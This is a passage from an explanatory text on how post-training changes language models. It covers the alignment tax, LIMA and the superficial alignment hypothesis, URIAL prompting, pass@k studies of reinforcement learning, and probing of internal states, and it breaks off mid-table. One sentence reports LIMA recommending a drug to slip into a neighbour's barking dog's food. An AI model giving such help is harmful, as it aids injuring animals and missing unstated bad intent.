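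Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. These customers had already written their prompts as documents for a base model to continue. The results hardly changed, although the larger models trained with ordinary text mixed in did slightly worse. This test is more convincing than the original because GPT-3 received the kind of prompt it needs.

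The researchers had no comparable check on how well the labelers guessed what each customer wanted. If a shop owner asked for a better product description, for example, a labeler might choose the livelier version when the owner needed one short enough to fit on the label. The researchers also generally told labelers to skip requests they lacked the expertise to judge, so the test is least informative about specialist questions. The 85% measures what paid labelers preferred but doesn't show whether those preferences can be trusted.

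### The cost of the training

Ouyang and colleagues measured computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at $10^{15}$ operations per second.

| Training of the 175B model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| original next-token training | 3,640 | 100% |
| example answers | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| RLHF with ordinary text mixed in | 60 | 1.6% |

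Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, points out that these figures leave out the cost of collecting human labels. Even so, Ouyang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's success supports this if the aim is to please labelers, but it doesn't mean that the small model had become as capable as the large one.

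### The alignment tax

Making a model better at following people's wishes can make it worse at other things, a loss researchers call an *alignment tax*. Ouyang and colleagues found it on several public tests, which they ran both with and without solved examples in the prompt. SQuAD tests reading comprehension, DROP tests counting or arithmetic about a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick which of four continuations makes sense. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models.

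| Test | Solved examples | GPT-3 | Example answers only | RLHF | RLHF with ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | no | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD | yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | no | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | no | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | no | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
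| French to English | yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

RLHF alone lowered all of these scores. Mixing ordinary text into the training raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. With solved examples, it also reversed all of the loss on SQuAD and about three-quarters of the loss in translation. Without examples, it improved the DROP score very little.

On DROP, reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the main cause of the decline. The model trained only on example answers scored 15.8 without solved examples but 35.9 with them, slightly more than GPT-3. It could evidently still do the task and had mostly changed how it responded by default. The scoring may have made the decline look worse, because DROP gives partial credit for words that overlap with a reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44" and the model writes "It was people aged 25 to 44", the answer contains all three reference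 words but also four others, so the standard formula gives it 60 instead of 100.

Style probably can't explain the whole tax. The solved examples show the model what an answer should look like, and the RLHF model still lost 18 points on SQuAD with them. (The columns are not exact successive stages of one model, because the RLHF models started from a version with less training on example answers.)

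A stronger KL penalty did not solve the problem. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers used the original GPT model as the reference and raised $\beta$ to 2.0, 100 times the normal value. The losses on SQuAD and DROP remained, and the reward fell sharply.

Labelers preferred the small InstructGPT's answers to those of the full GPT-3, but the small model did worse on DROP, a test of reading comprehension. With solved examples, it scored 24, compared with 35 for GPT-3.

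### Model size and the type of test

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic came to a more favorable conclusion about the tax. They trained models of various sizes on crowdworkers' comparisons, without a separate stage of training on example answers and without mixing in ordinary text. The small models' average score on seven public tests fell substantially. The average for the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters rose when the prompt contained no examples and stayed about the same when it did. The researchers call the improvement an *alignment bonus* and warn that research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

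OpenAI's results don't show the same benefit from size. Without the ordinary text, RLHF lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on SQuAD with solved examples by 11 points and the 175-billion-parameter model's by 18. The larger model's scores also fell further on translation and DROP.

The choice of tests may explain some of this disagreement. Most of Anthropic's tests are multiple-choice, so a model can score well without writing anything. The larger models improved on every test except TriviaQA, which requires them to write the answer. But both groups used HellaSwag, and only Anthropic's large models improved on it without ordinary text mixed into their training, so differences in training must matter too.

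Bai and colleagues also hired professional writers to write replies as the assistant. Crowdworkers preferred the model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. The researchers caution that this result probably doesn't represent performance on real tasks.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a similar comparison for a much stronger model. OpenAI ran the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams on GPT-4 before and after RLHF. The average was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Individual exams moved by far more:

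| Exam | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local section | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| AP Biology | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| SAT, mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| SAT, writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |

Some of these changes are probably noise. The GRE percentages are consistent with a 40-question test, on which a difference of ten percentage points is only four questions. The two mathematics exams also moved in opposite directions, so the results don't suggest a general change in mathematical ability.

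If RLHF mainly affects how a model responds, we would expect average scores on multiple-choice exams to stay the same, as they did. The exam format already makes clear what should come next, which removes a difficulty for base models. OpenAI says a fair comparison on written answers is difficult because its method of generating them probably works better with a model that follows instructions.

The difference can be very large for written answers. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), human graders marked answers to 222 questions about literature and language. The base versions of DeepSeek V3 and Ministral 3 14B received 2.7% and 2.5% of the possible points, far less than their fine-tuned relatives. The base models had different prompts and output limits, so these scores exaggerate or understate the gap by an unknown amount. Still, a base model can do much worse on written questions than one would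 expect from GPT-4's exam average.

### What each stage adds in open models

OpenAI's first recipe had three steps, but recent recipes are often longer and use more data. Tülu 3, an open recipe from Ai2, used about a million example answers and a million comparisons, according to Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026). *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe with eight successive stages.

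*Olmo 3* and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) both release the models saved after training on example answers, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, so others can test each stage separately. Instella-MoE's average scores for its base model (76.7) and final model (73.2) come from different sets of tests, so the lower figure doesn't show a decline.

In *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2 compared its models before and after the last stage of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This stage improved the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on two mathematics tests, MATH and GSM8K, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit constraints that a program can check. The 70-billion-parameter model gained less on MATH and IFEval and did not improve on GSM8K, probably because it already scored 93.5%. The smaller model's gains may be slightly overstated, since Ai2 chose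 that model's final version by its performance on MATH and IFEval. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell by 0.5 points in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger.

Longer reinforcement learning can bring much larger gains. Ai2 trained Olmo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model, for 21 more days on 224 GPUs. Data Phoenix, an AI news site, reports that this added more than 5 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, and more than 20 on IFBench, another test of instruction following. According to Lambert, the full run took about 28 days, and performance was still rising when it ended. The run used around 6,300 GPU-days, almost 20 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues needed for their summarizer, though the models and hardware were very different.

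The evidence suggests that training on example answers contributes most to a base model's ability to follow instructions, and training with verifiable rewards contributes most to its ability in mathematics. Training on comparisons mainly makes people like the answers more, and no stage adds much general knowledge. The table gives one measurement for each combination, some from experiments described earlier.

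| | Example answers | Comparisons | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets | InstructGPT kept to explicit limits more often than GPT-3 | *Tulu 3*: higher IFEval score, especially at 8B |
| Knowledge | Türkoğlu: MMLU changed little after training on conversations | *GPT-4 Technical Report*: exam average up 0.3 points | *Tulu 3*: MMLU down 0.2 to 0.5 points |
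| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B gained 10.5 points on AMC23 at the best learning rate | *GPT-4 Technical Report*: GRE up 10.0 points, SAT down 5.2 | Türkoğlu: DeepSeek-R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME |
| Chat preference | base Llama-2-7B won only 2.4% against its tuned copy | InstructGPT won 73% against example answers alone | not a direct target |

The measurements come from different models and tests, so the sizes of the gains in the table can't be compared with one another. The GPT-4 figures also show the difference between the base model and the finished one, which combines the effect of training on human comparisons with that of any earlier fine-tuning.

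It is unclear how much each of the first two stages contributes to chat preference. On the Bradley-Terry scale, training on comparisons accounts for a little more than half of InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3. But training on example answers alone was enough for Llama-2-7B to beat its base version almost every time. The two experiments used different requests, and people judged InstructGPT's answers while a language model judged Llama-2-7B's.

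The gain from a stage also depends on what came before it. In *Tulu 3*, training with verifiable rewards came last and only had to correct the errors that remained. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was not trained on example answers before reinforcement learning, so that stage also had to teach it to produce usable solutions. Ai2 saw a similarly large gain with Olmicro, the family of small base models described in *Introducing Olmicro*. According to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese news report, reinforcement learning applied directly to the 2.7-billion-parameter model raised its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 37.4% to 77.3%.

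Developers also order the training stages differently. In Apertus 1.5, reinforcement learning comes before DPO, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the example-answer stage for Olmo 3's Instruct model starts from a model already trained on the Think examples, so comparing the model before and after that stage would miss much of what example answers contribute.

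Researchers sometimes can't include the base model in a comparison. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compares the stories Olmo 3 7B writes after each of its three fine-tuning stages, but leaves out the base model because it did not write coherent stories and kept exceeding the word limit. Such a comparison can show what DPO and reinforcement learning add after fine-tuning on example answers, but not how much the model improves when it goes from being unable to do the task to being able to do it.

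## How much the base model could already do

Fine-tuning makes answers much more useful, but you can't tell from a higher score what the training changed. It may have given the model *new knowledge*, such as the result of an election held after its original training data ended. It may have given the model a *new ability* to solve problems it could not have solved before with any reasonable prompt or number of attempts. Or it may have provided *easier access* to something the base model could already do, but only with a good prompt or a lucky sample. People who argue about whether fine-tuning is "superficial" often mix up these claims, although evidence about a model's knowledge may be irrelevant to its abilities.

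### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that fine-tuning changes a model almost entirely by making its existing abilities easier to access. Their *superficial alignment hypothesis* is that a model gets almost all its knowledge and capabilities from next-token training, and that fine-tuning teaches it which formats to use when it interacts with people. They reasoned that, if this is true, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

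The researchers collected 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. Of these, 400 came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, and 50 from a public collection of language tasks. Another 150 were short pieces of fiction from Reddit, and the researchers wrote the last 200 themselves. The requests varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. They then fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, on these examples alone, without any comparisons or reinforcement learning.

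Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 requests. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These figures count ties in LIMA's favor, so people preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The assistants had different base models, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the fine-tuning from that of the original training. A fairer comparison used the same 65-billion-parameter base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca collection. LIMA usually did better than this model, although it was fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples.

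A smaller experiment gives better evidence that fine-tuning makes existing abilities easier to access. LIMA's training set contained no conversations with more than one exchange, and 15 of its 42 replies in ten test conversations failed to do what the user asked. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations and retrained the model, only 1 of 46 replies failed, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. It seems unlikely that the model learned how to hold a conversation from just 30 examples.

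Other behavior did not transfer as well. The training set included 13 answers that partly or fully refused a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive requests, but it often missed bad intentions that users did not state. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, it recommended a drug and explained how to give it.

### Comparing the models token by token

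Lin and colleagues tested the hypothesis by looking for where a base model and its fine-tuned version disagree. The fine-tuned model first wrote an answer, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the request and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the fine-tuned model's next token.

On 1,000 requests, the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B had the same first choice of token at 77.7% of positions. The fine-tuned model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or the beginnings of refusals. The two models differed most near the start of an answer. In an example about Chihuahuas, the breed's name, weight and length were mostly tokens that the base model would have chosen too, so the model evidently didn't learn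 these facts in fine-tuning.

This method makes the base model look more capable than it is, because at every step it continues the fine-tuned model's text instead of its own. After the words "The capital of France is", any decent language model will predict "Paris". But a base model given only the question may write another quiz question and never reach that point. Even if its first choice matched the fine-tuned model's 77.7% of the time, independently at each position, the two would agree on all of the first 20 tokens in only 0.6% of answers.

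Counting tokens also treats every token as equally important. If one model writes that a patient "can" take two medicines together and the other writes "cannot", they may agree on 99% of the tokens and still give opposite advice. In a calculation, one wrong digit can make every later step wrong. The experiment therefore shows that the two models make similar predictions in the same context, but not that they would write similar answers.

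### Replacing the training with a prompt

If a base model only needs the right context, a prompt might provide it. Lin and colleagues wrote URIAL, a 671-word prompt with general instructions and three example exchanges. The prompt by Askell and colleagues has about 4,600 words. Each example answer in URIAL responds warmly to the request, gives the details, usually as a list, and ends with a short summary. In one example, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines but offers constructive advice.

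GPT models rated the answers to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The base version of Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for its official fine-tuned version. For Llama-2-70B, the averages were 4.74 and 4.67. The base version of Llama-2-7B scored only 2.90 with a bare template and 4.33 with URIAL, while the fine-tuned version scored 4.47. In late 2023, these results looked like strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, although Lin and colleagues said that tasks such as coding and mathematics might still need fine-tuning.

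The result did not hold up well on newer models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested URIAL on MT-Bench in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). MT-Bench is a set of two-turn conversations in which a language model grades each reply from 1 to 10. The table gives the scores for the first and second replies.

| Model | Base with URIAL | Official fine-tuned version |
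|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61, then 6.61 | 7.37, then 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49, then 5.86 | 7.31, then 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71, then 5.09 | 8.96, then 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96, then 5.04 | 8.96, then 9.03 |

Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1 were the only models for which URIAL matched fine-tuning on the first reply, and Lin and colleagues had used both in their tests. URIAL did much worse on second replies, partly because its examples contain only one exchange each. Giving each example a second exchange raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-reply score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the fine-tuned model's 7.73. Adding more good examples to the prompt helped at first, but the gains stopped after 10 to 30.

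However, prompting sometimes works about as well as training. When Zhao and colleagues used the same high-quality examples for both methods, the first-reply scores were almost identical, though fine-tuning was clearly better on second replies. The official versions' lead on the first reply therefore probably comes from far more training, including training on preferences, and not simply from changing the weights.

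Some of URIAL's apparent success came from the decoding settings rather than the prompt. Lin and colleagues always selected the most likely token and penalized repetition. With those settings, the base version of Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first replies without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Random sampling made the base model much worse but hardly affected the fine-tuned one. Good answers were already near the top of the base model's predictions, and fine-tuning made it produce them reliably.

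The researchers also changed how questions and answers matched in the prompt. For Mistral-7B v0.2, three answers without their questions worked almost as well as the complete examples (6.94 against 6.99), much as Hewitt and colleagues later found for fine-tuning. But with six examples in the prompt, moving each answer to the next question lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 7.81 to 2.13. A base model will apparently follow the way its prompt pairs questions with answers, even when the pairing is wrong.

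### What more examples can add

Most of this evidence comes from ratings of how good an answer looks. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that such ratings can hide large differences in skill. They fine-tuned one copy of the base model Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy was right 14.7% of the time and the GSM8K copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems, using the LIMA study's instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time.

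They also fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Performance $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law,

$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ were 4, for example, doubling the data would improve performance by 19%. (This can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.)

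To find out what was improving, the researchers had GPT-4o classify the mistakes in the wrong answers. About 100 training examples removed most of the formatting errors that training could remove, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew past 1,000. This contradicts the idea that a small set of examples is always enough, but it doesn't prove that the model gained a new ability. The base model might already have been able to solve the same problems occasionally, and more training might have made it succeed more often.

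The researchers tested new knowledge separately, using 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. For each event, they wrote a direct question, such as who had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. They tested the base model and a copy fine-tuned on other multi-step questions. The table shows the percentage each model got right, first for direct questions and then for two-step questions.

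| Model | No new information | After training on the events | With the event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 8, then 12 | 65, then 37 | 49, then 34 |
| fine-tuned on reasoning first | 32, then 27 | 81, then 55 | 86, then 71 |

Fine-tuning can add facts, since it raised the base model's score on direct questions from 8% to 65%. The higher score partly measures memorization, because the model had trained on the same questions. Its score also rose by 25 points on two-step questions, which it hadn't trained on.

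Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on reasoning also helps a model learn and use new facts. The evidence for learning is modest. The copy fine-tuned on reasoning was already 15 points ahead on two-step questions before it received any new information, and training on the events increased its lead only to 18. Its lead grew to 37 points when the event was in the prompt, so the clearest benefit was in using information from the prompt.

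These results show that fine-tuning can sometimes add knowledge. They are consistent with Zhou and colleagues' claim that models learn almost everything before fine-tuning, because ordinary example answers contain few facts that a base model has never seen.

### Measuring the question in bits

The two sides of this debate often mean different things by "capability". Some researchers call fine-tuning superficial if it takes few examples, others if it changes few weights, and others if a prompt can replace it. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) propose a single measure, the length of the shortest program that makes a model reach a given score.

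They define a task $T$ as a supply of inputs, such as grade-school mathematics problems, together with a rule for scoring outputs. A program $P$ takes an input and produces an output, and its score is the average over all inputs. The *complexity* of the task at a target score $\delta$ is then

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

A program that solves 90% of the mathematics problems without a language model would have to be very long, since it needs to handle English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. Now let the program use a model's weights, $\theta$, without counting them in its length:

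$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The difference, $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, is the amount of information the weights contain about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general. But any program that reaches the target gives an upper limit on the shortest length, so the researchers searched for short ones. Some of their programs contain a prompt with a few solved examples. Others contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering. The longest contain weight changes computed in advance, usually as an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. The length includes the Python script but not the standard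 software libraries it uses.

The programs use the model's own predictions to compress the examples they store. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. In the example from the start of the report, the model gave "France", "is" and "Paris" probabilities of 0.05, 0.6 and 0.9, so the three tokens take $4.3 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 5.2$ bits, compared with 120 bits as ordinary text. The higher the probability the model gives to an example, the less that example adds to the length of the program.

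With an empty prompt, the three base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text) raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The script for running a prompt is 3,704 bits, so if this program used a prompt, as most of the shortest ones did, only 654 bits described the task. A similar program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4 for translating English into French.

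The measure also helps explain why Raghavendra and colleagues found that performance keeps improving with more examples. A program of 151 kilobytes raised Olmo3-32B's score on GSM8K to 78.4%, only 6.2 points higher than a program about 1/275 as long. Programs much longer than 151 kilobytes did not do substantially better. Whether the task looks superficial depends on the target score, because reaching 72% took very little information and the next few points took far more.

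The number of weights that fine-tuning changes does not necessarily show how much information it adds. Earlier work had compressed the changes to about one bit per parameter. At that rate, the changes to SmolLM3, the smallest model in the study, would take about 3 billion bits. The whole mathematics training set takes only about 30 million bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training could be a hundredth of the size.

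Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models at different stages of training. A randomly initialized Olmo3-7B never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, whatever program they used. After next-token training, the best program reached 67.6%, but it was about 5 million bits long. The best program for IFEval, the instruction-following test, was about 25 million bits long. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved either score. Post-training therefore reduced the program length needed for near-best performance by a factor of roughly 500 on GSM8K and 2,500 on IFEval.

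This is what we would expect if post-training made existing skills easier to access. But the researchers point out that the post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training data for GSM8K and IFEval. The weights therefore already contained some of the information that a program would otherwise have supplied. The best scores also rose. SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K went from 58.4% to 82.8%, so post-training either added some ability or gave access to skills that none of the programs had brought out.

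A more basic limitation of program length as a measure is that it ignores running time. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a short program can learn to play very well by playing against itself for long enough. Chess is therefore a simple task by this measure, even though the program acquires great skill as it runs. Similarly, a short program for adapting a language model shows that the adaptation needs little outside information, but the model could still learn something new by practicing.

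### The same dispute about reasoning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model learns from its own attempts. This training has greatly raised scores in mathematics, but researchers disagree about whether the trained models can solve problems that their base models could not.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving both models many attempts. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If it has a chance $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

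$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first 90% of the time but never solves the second. Their pass@k scores are:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

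The trained model is much better if it gets one attempt, but the base model can solve more problems if it gets many.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern with Qwen2.5 and Llama models on mathematics, coding and problems with images. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. The base models could solve almost all the problems that the trained models could solve.

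With so many attempts, a model might get the right number by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems. On 25 GSM8K problems, the base model was right at least once but less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one solution had correct reasoning. Luck is even less likely to explain the coding results, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

We would expect this if reinforcement learning mainly reweights answers the starting model can already give. The researchers also tested six reinforcement learning algorithms, and with each, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. By this measure, training made only part of the base model's ability easy to access.

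Training on example solutions had a different effect. A small Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This suggests that examples from a more capable model can teach new ways of solving problems as well as style.

Pass@k is a limited measure of ability, because a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. The result also depends on how many attempts the researchers allow. If a base model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, 1,024 attempts will almost always fail. If training raised that chance to 50%, the model would seem to have gained a new ability, although the base model could already produce the correct solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a proof with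 enough attempts. The difference between gaining a new ability and making an existing one easier to access is therefore a matter of degree, and any dividing line depends on how many attempts count as reasonable.

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would let the trained models overtake their base models. *ProRL* (2025), short for "prolonged reinforcement learning", argues that it does and that earlier experiments stopped too soon. Karan and Du (2025) give an argument for the other side in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They leave the base model's weights unchanged and change only how they sample its answers.

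Better sampling can help because a model's correct answers may agree with each other while its mistakes are scattered. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.30 and each of 70 wrong answers 0.01. Squaring all the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the correct answer's probability to 93%. When sampling alone can achieve as much as training, the ability did not require the training. But sharpening the probabilities this way increases errors when the most likely answer is wrong, so it can't replace everything that training does.

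The most recent evidence suggests that a model can get past its base model's limits with outside help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the edge of what a model can solve. A teacher then guides the model on those problems, and reinforcement learning strengthens the new ways of reasoning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. This fits the earlier result with DeepSeek-R1's solutions, since the new reasoning came from a teacher, but it doesn't show that a model can make the same progress without one.

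### Base models that have already read assistant text

All these comparisons assume that a base model has learned only from ordinary text. That assumption was reasonable for LLaMA, which Meta released about three months after ChatGPT. It is much less reasonable now, because web pages contain many copied conversations with assistants, and developers often add instruction data, worked solutions and dialogues before post-training officially begins.

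Developers often do this in *mid-training*, a stage of next-token training on selected data that follows the main stage. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, SmolLM3 trained on 8 trillion tokens in its main stage and another 3.2 trillion before post-training. Olmo 3 7B trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in its main stage, then another 150 billion. Even those 150 billion were more than three times the 45 billion tokens of post-training data for the Olmo 3 family. If a developer moved a million example answers from post-training to mid-training, the resulting "base model" would seem to need much less fine-tuning.

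Vergara-Browne and colleagues partly avoided this problem by mostly using checkpoints from the end of the main stage. Mid-training therefore can't explain why such short programs worked on those models. But their comparison of models before and after post-training seems to start from the same checkpoints. If so, some of the improvement they attribute to post-training may have come from mid-training.

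The problem also affects the dispute about reasoning. Yue and colleagues ran most of their mathematics experiments on Qwen2.5, whose base models answer bare questions so readily that other researchers suspect the models were trained on question-and-answer text. For coding and images, they started from models that had already been instruction-tuned or had learned from a stronger model's solutions. Their results can show that reinforcement learning added little to those starting points, but not that the models had learned to reason from ordinary text.

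A cleaner experiment would train two base models that differ only in whether their data includes assistant text, then measure how much fine-tuning each one needs. But the researchers would still have to decide what counts as assistant text. Stack Exchange had millions of questions with helpful answers long before there were chatbots, and 400 of LIMA's 1,000 examples came from it.

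## What changes inside the model

Most of the experiments so far compare what models write. But two models can produce the same answer through different computations, and a model can give a wrong answer even though its internal states contain the right one. Researchers therefore also study how post-training changes the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer.

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer computes an *internal state*, a list of several thousand numbers, for every token. A token's state can depend on the states of earlier tokens but not later ones. The model predicts the next token from the final layer's state for the last token.

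### How researchers compare internal states

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that tries to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a single internal state $h$:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

The researcher fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on labeled examples, leaves the language model unchanged, and tests the probe on new examples. To compare the base and tuned models, the researcher can fit a probe on the base model's states and apply it to the tuned model's. If the probe still works, both models store the property in much the same way. A successful probe shows only that the states contain the information, and the model may never use it.

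To find out which states matter, researchers exchange them, a method called *activation patching*. They run both versions on the same prompt, replace some of one model's states at one layer with the other's, and let the first model finish. This works because the two versions have the same architecture and began with the same weights. If $s$ is a model's score on some task, the share of the difference that the exchange transferred is

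$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{recipient}}}{s_{\text{donor}} - s_{\text{recipient}}}.$$

If the recipient scores 0.2, the donor 0.8 and the patched model 0.65, patching has closed 75% of the gap between recipient and donor. In *model stitching*, researchers instead combine the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of the other.

Probes and exchanges require a researcher to choose a property or task in advance. A *crosscoder* looks for differences without that choice. It learns one dictionary of *features* for both models and describes each pair of states as a sum of a few of them. Leaving out constants,

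$$h_{\text{base}} \approx \sum_i f_i\, u_i, \qquad h_{\text{tuned}} \approx \sum_i f_i\, v_i.$$

The strength $f_i$ of a feature is the same for both models, but its direction can differ between the base model ($u_i$) and the tuned model ($v_i$). If $u_i$ is almost zero and $v_i$ is not, the feature seems to exist only in the tuned model. However, the base model may also use the feature weakly, because crosscoder training penalizes the use of many features, and this penalty can push a small $u_i$ to zero.

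### Having the information and giving the answer

In *Represented but misread*, the psychologist Jochen Laubrock asked six base models and their tuned versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The models had 4 to 12 billion parameters. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 summaries of textbook chapters.

Many models gave nearly every text the same answer, so Laubrock looked at how strongly each model preferred "AI" to "human" for each text. Let $A$ be the chance that a random AI text gets a stronger preference for "AI" than a random human text does. The measure of sensitivity is

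$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(A),$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. Guessing gives 0, and a $d'$ of 1 means that the model orders 76% of such pairs correctly. A general tendency to say "human" doesn't affect $d'$, because it shifts the preference for every text equally.

Probes separated the texts well. Their median $d'$ was 1.35 on the chat messages, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries, which correspond to ranking 83%, 97% and more than 99% of pairs correctly. The models' own answers separated the texts far less well. The base version of Gemma 3 12B had the best score, 1.64 on the textbook summaries, and post-training lowered it to 0.68. With the same prompt, the tuned version did worse than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average. The average drop was similar across three prompt wordings, but only 8 of the 18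 combinations of model and text type got worse with all three.

Some scores were well below zero. The tuned Qwen3 8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments, so it ordered only about 24% of pairs correctly. Features typical of AI texts must have pushed its answers towards "human". On the chat messages, most tuned models treated long words, nouns and difficult prose as signs of AI. But the AI messages used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students'. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing from earlier assistants, but the data can't be used to test this.

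Classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes or better, so the evidence of who wrote each text was in the wording of the texts. The probes' success shows that the models kept this evidence, not that they had internally identified who wrote each text.

The same study found the opposite effect on true and false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The table gives $d'$ for 748 pairs of these statements. The highest possible score is 4.54.

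| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
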